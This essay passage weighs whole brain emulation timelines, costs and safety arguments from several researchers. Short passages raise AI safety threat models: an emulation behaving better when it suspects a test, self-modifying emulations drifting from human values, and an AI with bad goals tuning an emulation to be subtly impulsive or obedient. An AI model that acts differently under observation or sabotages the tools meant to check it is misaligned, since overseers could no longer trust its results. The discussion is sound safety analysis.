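This estimate is weak because it relies on a few people's impressions and assumes a constant rate of progress. Researchers cannot easily judge what fraction of the work is done when nobody knows how much is needed in total.

Even in Hanson's scenario, emulation's lead over other methods would be short in calendar time. *Researcher Returns Diminish*, a post on his blog, assumes that AI research advances in step with the economy. The world economy now doubles every 15 years, so three centuries of progress corresponds to 20 doublings. If ems arrived halfway, ten doublings would remain. Hanson thinks an economy of ems might double every month, so those ten doublings could take ten months. Bostrom also expected AI to follow emulation, and called AI the "ultimately more powerful form of machine intelligence".

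Hanson later allowed that emulation might not come first. In a post quoted in *Contra Hanson on AI Risk*, he says the next great economic transition will most likely come from AI, perhaps as brain emulations but "perhaps also in more alien forms".

### Machine learning in late 2026

AI has since advanced much faster than Hanson's estimate implied. The leading systems are large neural networks that work as agents, carrying out long tasks in many steps. They write most of the code at the companies that develop them and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

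These systems still fail at many things that people do well, so they do not yet meet the definition of machine intelligence above. But they already do some paid professional work, while nobody has yet emulated a worm.

### When could a human emulation run?

Schons gives the following estimates in his 2026 essay. Each assumes success at the previous stage.

| Brain | When | Cost | Margin of error |
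|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or larval fish | In 3 to 8 years | About $100 million | None given |
| Mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Up to 10 times the cost and 10 more years |
| Human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Up to 10 times the cost and 20 to 50 more years |

Schons describes the mouse and human figures as optimistic. With the extra years, a human emulation could arrive between the late 2040s and the late 2090s. The cost estimate also depends on mapping becoming cheaper, since he estimates that a first human connectome alone would cost about $100 billion with today's equipment. All the dates are for generic brains, not ones matched to a particular individual.

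In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033. To emulate a mouse in the 2030s, modellers would have to turn the finished map into a working brain within a few years, which nobody has yet managed for the worm.

The first human emulation might also be too expensive to employ. Schons estimates that a human brain made of the simplest model neurons would need about 20,000 graphics chips. Renting them at $2 per chip per hour would cost $40,000 an hour. Even if the emulation ran at normal human speed, it would cost 200 times as much as a specialist paid $200 an hour. Hanson's typical em runs about a thousand times faster than a person, so his scenario requires much better hardware as well as a working emulation.

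### The slowest steps

Scanning is slow because a human brain is large and the details that matter are tiny. The Wellcome Trust estimated that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would take about 240,000 microscope-years. Expansion microscopy might reduce this to about 16,000 if engineers can combine the fastest light-based microscopes with an expansion method that shows every synapse. Finishing in one year would then take 16,000 microscopes and well over a thousand people or robots to prepare the tissue. Each additional round of staining to show more kinds of protein would add to the work.

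Learning how synapses change could take longer, and nobody knows how much longer. Researchers can grow neurons in a dish, stimulate them, wait, and then preserve and examine them. The neurons take one to three months to mature, and each yields a reading at only one moment because imaging a synapse in full detail destroys the tissue. Researchers don't know whether they need closer to a million readings, which might cost about $100 million, or a hundred million, which might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

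Researchers also cannot record every neuron in a large living brain, so they would have to infer much of its activity from structure and molecules. Schons calls this approach surprisingly underexplored. He suggests a series of increasingly large studies, costing tens of millions of dollars, to find out what data it needs.

Testing adds further delay. A team that scanned a human brain and then discovered that it had missed an important protein could not scan the same brain again. The team would therefore be wise to emulate at least one mouse first and check that the emulation still learned normally after weeks of simulated life. Comparing the emulation with living mice would also take weeks.

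### Could AI speed up emulation?

AI has already made tracing neurons much cheaper, and it could also help to design experiments and fit models. The Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023) summarises a proposal by Robert McIntyre of the brain-preservation company Nectome, who suggested at the meeting that someone could upload a human brain within five years. He thought that transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models, could learn the structural "language" of the brain, and that researchers could scan every synapse within a year for less than $100 million.

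More than three years later, the largest human map at the level of synapses still covers a cubic millimetre. Schons's estimate for a first human connectome is about a thousand times McIntyre's. AI could narrow that gap by taking over the proofreading that people still do, but the cost of preparing and imaging the tissue would remain.

The effect of AI on the total time is easy to express. If a project needs *P* years of physical work and *D* years of work on computers, done one after the other, and AI makes the computer work *k* times faster, the project takes

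*T = P + D/k*

*T* never falls below *P*, however large *k* becomes. The Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome could take 17 years, including about five of imaging. If AI did everything else instantly, the project would still take about five years. Buying 100 microscopes instead of 20 could cut the imaging to one year, but that depends on having the money and on factories being able to build them. More microscopes would not make neurons mature sooner or preservatives soak into tissue faster.

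Schons doubts that gains from AI will multiply across a long series of steps, each of which can fail and delay the next. He adds that much of the skill comes from years of laboratory practice, and that research on human brain tissue raises ethical questions that take time to resolve.

A superintelligent AI would do much better, but it would probably still need more than a year, and six months would be very optimistic. These estimates assume that it had about $10 billion for equipment, could work out most of the missing rules from simulations and made no serious mistakes. It would have to find the rules, test them on a mouse and then scan a human brain, largely in that order. An AI that could run this project would already be a machine intelligence, so emulation would not have been the first method to produce one.

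Less capable AI could speed up emulation, but it would speed up AI research too. The second effect is probably larger, because AI researchers can run most of their experiments on computers. Emulation would have a much better chance of coming first if AI progress stalled for decades or governments stopped it.

### Would brain-like AI come first?

Part of the knowledge needed for an emulation might be enough to build a different kind of AI. Bostrom calls this neuromorphic AI, which borrows some of the brain's methods without copying its biology in full. He thought that work on emulation would probably spill over into neuromorphic AI before it produced even a crude, distorted emulation. It could happen in four steps:

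1. Researchers studying small pieces of brain discover a rule by which synapses learn, or a circuit that the cortex uses again and again.
2. The same rule or circuit turns out to work in many parts of the brain, so researchers don't need a map of the whole brain to understand it.
3. Engineers put it into an artificial network with simple neurons, leaving out the ion channels, the glia and the body.
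4. They train the network on ordinary data, so it doesn't need any person's connectome.

Engineers could do all this while the scanning of a whole human brain had hardly begun. Sandberg and Bostrom also mention that an efficient simulation of the cortex's circuits and learning rules could serve as a general learning system.

Grace argued in the reading group's discussion that emulation might nevertheless cause an abrupt jump in what machines can do. Most technologies improve gradually because people have to design each version, but with emulation people would be copying a finished technology from nature. She compared this to picking the lock on a store of advanced nanotechnology, where most of the progress gives the thief nothing until the lock opens.

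Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, replied that learning useful principles from the brain and copying it in detail lie on a continuum. As researchers learned more, they could improve other kinds of AI, reproduce particular human abilities and make emulations cheaper to run. He therefore thought rapid AI progress was more likely than emulation. He agreed that a huge jump was possible if scanning and computing improved while understanding of the brain remained very poor.

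Work on the fruit fly partly supports Grace's view. Researchers have had a wiring diagram of its whole brain since 2024, and it has not led to a major advance in AI. A connectome records a brain's connections at one moment, but not the rule by which growth and learning produced them. If the first large human maps come from electron microscopes, they will have the same limitation. Neuromorphic AI would depend more on experiments that show synapses changing than on these maps.

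Neuroscience has also contributed less to AI recently than it did at the start. The first artificial neural networks were inspired by neurons, and networks for recognising images were based partly on the layout of the visual cortex. But the transformer, introduced in 2017, was designed with little input from neuroscience. In one well-known case, AI research came first. Richard Sutton published a method of learning from prediction errors in 1988, nine years before neuroscientists reported that the brain's dopamine neurons seem to signal similar errors.

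Before the 2023 meeting, some people had worried that emulation research would speed up AI, though Foresight Institute says there was no consensus. A single project would probably have little effect. If neuroscience accounts for 3 percent of current AI progress, and a $100 million project adds 7 percent to a year's spending on the relevant neuroscience, the project would bring AI forward by less than a day. This calculation leaves out the chance of a single important discovery, which is hard to estimate from past averages.

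Children learn to talk from tens of millions of words, while developers train language models on trillions. A learning rule in the cortex may explain some of that difference. If so, engineers could start using it once someone worked it out, perhaps decades before anyone could run a whole human brain.

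## Would emulated people be a safer form of machine intelligence?

Some supporters of whole-brain emulation care more about making machine intelligence safer than about reaching it sooner. They fear that engineers will build an AI more capable than any person but fail to give it goals that people can live with. Getting an AI to pursue the goals people want it to have is called alignment. An accurate emulation of a decent person would start with that person's decent goals.

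The problem of matching one individual matters again for this argument. An emulation of any healthy human brain would be enough for machine intelligence, but some people with healthy brains should not be trusted with great power.

### The case for emulated people

In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, Salamon and Shulman describe emulations as a known quantity compared with other AI. An emulation would have human values and, at first, roughly human abilities, so people could design many of the safeguards before the technology existed. A project could also choose to scan people with a long record of honesty and good judgement.

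The emulations could then work on alignment faster than anyone else. Salamon and Shulman imagine an arms race in which one country is four years ahead, as they say the United States was with the nuclear bomb. If that country's emulations ran a thousand times faster than people, the lead would give them 4,000 years to work out safety measures. Computers would also seem slow to fast emulations, so they could more easily keep track of the AI programs they were experimenting with.

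The estimate of 4,000 years depends on hardware that nobody has. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo by a writer known online as djbinder, puts the top speed of an early emulation at about five times normal. The computer has to update every neuron for each 0.1 milliseconds of simulated time, and it must finish one update before starting the next. At five times normal speed, it has 20 microseconds for each update. Calculating what the neurons do takes about 11 microseconds, and the chips need the rest to exchange signals. At ten times normal speed, it would have 10 microseconds, less than the calculation alone takes. At the fivefold speed, a four-year lead would allow 20 years of work, and a hundred emulations would cost about $35 billion a year at the rental prices given earlier.

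### Why trust depends on the match

People trust someone because of how that person has behaved, often over many years and under pressure. The scanned person's record is evidence about the emulation only if the emulation has the same character and would keep it in situations that person never faced, such as running faster than a biological brain or meeting a hundred copies of itself.

Intelligence may be easier to copy than character. djbinder points out that people who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while drugs, lack of sleep and small genetic differences affect learning, mood and behaviour. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for how its synapses change might therefore be coherent but have a different personality, like someone who had taken a drug for years. Byrnes worries similarly about innate drives, such as those behind compassion. If modellers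 got these wrong, the emulation could be as clever as the original without being safe. He suggests they could run such an emulation for a minute or so and ask it what felt wrong.

Suppose a project scans a researcher whose colleagues have trusted her for 20 years. The emulation matches her on every test of memory, reasoning, language and attention, but a small error in its simulated synapses has weakened its impulse control. When a dangerous shortcut would solve a problem under pressure, she takes it one time in a million, while the emulation takes it one time in 100,000. The table uses these invented rates to show how likely each is to take at least one dangerous shortcut, assuming that each temptation is independent.

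| Situation | Temptations | Original's chance | Emulation's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A battery of 200 tests | 200 | 0.02 percent | 0.2 percent |
| One copy at normal speed for ten years, with one temptation a week | 520 | 0.05 percent | 0.5 percent |
| 100 copies at five times normal speed for one year, with one temptation per week of their time | 26,000 | 2.6 percent | 23 percent |

The battery would almost certainly miss the difference. To be 95 percent confident that the emulation's lapse rate was below one in 100,000, testers would need about 300,000 staged temptations without a lapse. They could spread these over many copies, but the emulation might behave better if it suspected a test. Testers also could not measure the original's lapse rate, because nobody could put a living person through that many temptations.

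The copies would not be independent either. If they all started from the same saved state and met the same temptation, they would tend to respond alike. A hundred copies of one researcher might all make a mistake that a hundred different researchers could catch in one another's work. A difference in impulse control might not appear until the emulation was under severe stress, much as the hidden differences between crabs appeared only at extreme temperatures.

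Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, discusses groups of related emulations whose members are willing to sacrifice themselves for the group. *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on Hanson's blog, quotes Shulman's account of how such a group could keep its members' values the same. Each copy would work for a short time and agree to be deleted, and a fresh copy of the same saved state would take its place. This would stop the copies from drifting, but it would not fix an error already in the saved state, such as weak impulse control, which every fresh copy would inherit. Long research projects would also be harder, because each new copy would have to learn from notes what the previous one had worked out.

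### A person who can copy and change themselves

Even an emulation that perfectly matched a person could be dangerous, since people who behave well with ordinary power may behave badly with much more. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* warns that uploading could cause humanity to lose control of the world or go extinct.

Salamon and Shulman do not expect a world of emulations to be stable. Emulated researchers could design other kinds of AI faster than living ones can, so emulation might be only a short stage on the way to them. Emulations could also try to improve themselves. The brain's design is tangled, but an emulation could try variations on copies of itself, keep one that worked and spread it to other computers at once. Salamon and Shulman warn that brains altered this way could quickly become inhuman.

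The modified emulation would be hard to check, because its fitness score would fall whether the change had made the person wiser or more ruthless. The original's past behaviour would be a poor guide to how it would act. Someone with slightly weak impulse control would be more likely to accept a tempting upgrade before testing it properly, and the upgrade might weaken their restraint further.

The safety of emulations would also depend on how quickly they became powerful. In *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, Eckersley and Sandberg (2014) conclude that emulation is probably safer if it comes sooner, because slower computers would make its effects more gradual. They also suggest, less confidently, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. There would then be more emulations at the start, which could make it harder for copies of one person to dominate.

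### The power of whoever owns the hardware

Whoever controlled the computer could pause, copy, edit or delete an emulated person. Salamon and Shulman give the example of saving a copy at a moment of peak productivity and restarting from it whenever the person begins to feel differently. They note that "Big Brother" could use the same method to keep someone's goals fixed. The passages quoted in *Shulman On Superorgs* describe a group that checks its copies' loyalty through exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of their software. A dictator could use these methods as easily as a cautious research team could.

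Even an exact copy of an honest person could do harm, because its owner could control everything it saw and heard. The copy might then give sincere advice based on false information, and people who trusted the original might trust that advice. The public would need some way to check the emulation's circumstances as well as its character.

In Gizmodo's *What Will Life Be Like When Digital Brains Outnumber Humans?*, Hanson says that we cannot predict from supply and demand whether emulations would be slaves or free citizens. He adds that slavery brings little profit when wages are barely enough to live on, as he expects emulations' wages to be. But an owner who wanted soldiers or secret police would care more about obedience than wages. Thieves might also want copies, for example to question an official's emulation thousands of times until it revealed a secret.

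Eckersley and Sandberg think the danger of emulation depends heavily on computer security. If owners can protect their computing time, they expect emulation to be comparatively safe, and publishing the technology openly to make it safer still. If computing time is easy to steal, emulation is more likely to destabilise relations between countries, and openness could make matters worse. They tentatively favour open research. Even good security against theft would not protect emulations from their owners.

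Some of the proposed safety measures might also wrong the emulations. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, say that AI development should avoid both creating dangerous systems and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. If emulated people merit that consideration, it would be hard to justify repeatedly deceiving one to test their loyalty and then deleting them.

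### The case that emulation research is harmful

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen thinks a truly human emulation would be worth its risks but that trying to build one would probably do harm. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* (2026) sets out his argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. A human emulation has to reproduce many different features of the brain. Some are much harder to measure or model than others, so researchers will succeed with them one at a time.
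2. Long before they finish, they will be able to make partial emulations. These may not think or speak. An accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count.
3. As with the neuromorphic AI described earlier, developers can scale up and train these parts without needing the result to be human.
4. A partial emulation can therefore speed up other AI without having the human values that would make a complete one safe.
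5. Most projects that make serious progress will stop somewhere in the middle.

Benson-Tilsen estimates that solving between 5 and 95 percent of the problems would be quite bad. He adds that AI safety research has followed the same pattern, advancing AI's abilities without finding a way to align it.

Using machine learning to fill gaps in the data would make the problem worse. Training a system to be useful is easier than training it to be human, so the filled-in parts would probably work well without matching the person's own. Benson-Tilsen imagines an emulation that behaves like a human for 30 seconds, then gradually diverges as it learns in an inhuman way. Modellers could leave out learning and copy only the brain's fast electrical activity. That would reveal less about how brains learn, but he thinks an emulation that behaved correctly for only a minute would be about as useful as existing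 language models.

Benson-Tilsen thinks it implausible that a project could keep its work secret until it had a complete human emulation, since the project would be large and would probably take many years. Even knowing that a method works could help outsiders.

Other people are less worried about such by-products. Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* reports that Koene and Sandberg concluded that emulation research might not help AI much, because emulating a brain doesn't necessarily require understanding its algorithms. Benson-Tilsen, however, thinks neuroscience has contributed little to AI so far because it has made little progress, and that a project close to emulating a human would have made much more.

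Some organisations want to use brain research to improve AI. Benson-Tilsen mentions Flourish, a company with $500 million in funding. A neuroscientist there says the aim is to discover the brain's "core algorithm". Payne (2024), in *A roadmap to scale connectomics to entire mammalian brains*, lists more human-like AI among the reasons for E11 Bio's work. These organisations may not succeed, but their interest means that people would be ready to use whatever an emulation project discovered.

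### Why Byrnes supports connectomics

Byrnes partly agrees. In the comments on Benson-Tilsen's post, he says that if someone announced plans for emulation research without giving details, he would guess that the work was harmful. But he is enthusiastic about mapping connectomes, because he thinks the maps would help much more with alignment than with making AI more capable.

His reason is that different parts of the brain do different jobs. He thinks the cortex runs one large learning algorithm, much the same throughout, and that understanding this algorithm is the dangerous part. A connectome shows what a cortex has learned, but not how it learned. Neuroscientists have also published tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex, so he doubts a complete map would add much.

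The hypothalamus and brainstem contain the circuits behind innate drives, which Byrnes thinks include the drives that make people care about one another. These regions consist of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job. Researchers carefully characterise only about ten groups a year, so at that rate the work would take centuries. A connectome would help them decide which groups to study, though it would not explain the groups by itself.

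Byrnes therefore wants researchers to understand the social drives before the cortex's learning algorithm. If they understood the algorithm first, engineers could build a powerful brain-like AI without knowing how to make it compassionate. Understanding the drives first would also make modellers less likely to produce an emulated person who is clever but has the wrong drives.

Benson-Tilsen is unsure about this. He says his argument is mainly about projects that aim at a complete human emulation, and he gives some weight to the case for connectomics alone. But he thinks publishing a connectome would probably make partial emulations much easier, and that the human cortex might still hold useful surprises. He also doubts that anyone can reliably tell which research will help alignment more than it helps AI in general. He compares funders to used-car buyers, who should leave a lot that may have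 a good car if they can't tell which one it is.

Byrnes accepts that connectomics could make powerful AI arrive slightly sooner. He thinks researchers should accept this only in return for a large benefit, but shouldn't rule it out entirely, because he sees no way to delay powerful AI forever. Benson-Tilsen values delay more. He also doubts that people can learn to align a powerful mind without addressing how intelligence works.

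Byrnes has the better argument about spillover from the cortex, at least for wiring diagrams, as the fly connectome's lack of effect on AI suggests. His argument about benefits is less secure because it works best if engineers build AI with brain-like innate drives. Today's leading systems are designed differently, and it is unclear how a map of the circuits behind human compassion would help align them. Timing is another problem, since Byrnes suggests that even a basic human connectome might not exist until 2040 or 2050.

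### Would emulations help if they came in time?

djbinder concludes that "the safety case is weak", even if emulations were available when people needed them. The memo considers the period in which people first develop AI as capable as themselves and then superintelligence. It leaves aside what emulations might contribute in the longer term.

The most common proposal is to copy trusted people and have them work quickly. djbinder objects that living people and other AI would do the work far more cheaply. The roughly 20,000 chips needed for one emulation could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model. Errors in the emulation could also leave the emulated person "effectively drunk or insane".

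djbinder doubts that even an accurate emulation would be more trustworthy than other AI. Developers can see more of what happens inside a language model and will have spent far more effort on designing and testing it. This comparison is less one-sided than it sounds. Developers still have no reliable way to read a model's goals from its internal activity, and people have long experience of judging one another's characters. But that experience comes from people with bodies, who live at normal speed and can't copy themselves.

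A more ambitious plan would start with an emulated person and gradually make them superintelligent. djbinder thinks the effects of changing a brain would probably be harder to predict than those of changing an engineered system. Under another plan, alignment researchers would only study an emulation to learn how human values work. djbinder replies that researchers can already interview living people and run experiments with them, and that language models have learned a great deal about human values from human writing.

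Emulations would be most useful if governments agreed to stop developing other AI for long enough to finish them. Funding emulation research now could help by making them available before such a ban collapsed. If a ban has a constant chance *h* of collapsing each month, emulations take *T* months to build and earlier funding saves *Δ* months, the probability that the time saved makes the difference is about

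*V = hΔe^(−hT)*

djbinder assumes that emulations would take 12 months to build with the help of advanced AI, and that spending $100 million beforehand would save 0.3 months. *V* is then at most about 0.9 percent, when *h* is one in 12. The ban is unlikely to last exactly the right length of time, so djbinder uses 0.3 percent.

The other inputs are a 10 percent chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10 percent chance that governments could agree on a ban. In that case, djbinder supposes that having emulations before the ban collapsed would lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by ten percentage points. The expected benefit of spending $100 million is therefore

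*0.003 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.000003*

or a reduction of three in a million in the risk. djbinder doubts that this is a good use of the money compared with other ways of reducing risk. All of these probabilities are guesses, so the result could easily be wrong by a factor of ten or more. It also leaves out the harm that Benson-Tilsen fears.

### How progress in other AI changes the argument

Schons began working on brain emulation mainly to reduce the risks of advanced AI. He hoped that transferring thought and behaviour from human brains into AI would make it share human values. In his 2026 essay, he writes that he is now "less certain about this assumption" because AI is developing so fast. He still supports emulation for other reasons, such as testing treatments for mental illness and studying how the brain produces consciousness.

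His doubt is reasonable. The plan to use fast emulations for safety research was more attractive when it seemed they might arrive before other kinds of machine intelligence. Other AI can now do a growing share of research work, and an early emulation would be slower and far more expensive. *Digital people could make AI safer* supports the general idea but accepts that digital people have only a small chance of arriving first. It suggests that the neuroscience might be useful sooner, for example in devices that connect brains to computers.

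Progress in AI also weakens the claim that emulation research is harmful. AI companies are now advancing quickly without help from neuroscience, so a discovery about the cortex would probably make only a small difference. One commenter on Benson-Tilsen's post argues that leaks of such discoveries hardly matter, because either governments ban AI research or the companies build superintelligence anyway. Benson-Tilsen replies that a ban is when leaks would matter, because emulation research would be a hidden form of AI research and make the ban harder to maintain. He adds that an emulation could protect people from other AI only if it could do something that AI could not. In that case, the project would have put that ability into a computer before it had emulated a complete human.

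The last point is too strong, because an emulation might be valuable for its character rather than for any new ability. But his point about a ban is a serious problem for supporters of emulation. Emulated people would have the best chance of helping during a long pause in other AI, which is also when by-products of the research could do the most damage. Anyone who supports emulation as part of a pause would need a way to stop others from using the partial results.

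If nobody pauses AI development, advanced AI will probably do much of the work of building the first human emulation. People would then have to trust that AI to copy the person accurately. An AI with bad goals could produce an emulation that passed every cognitive test but was slightly more impulsive or obedient than the original. An emulated person would be a poor safeguard against an AI that had chosen the emulation's parameters.
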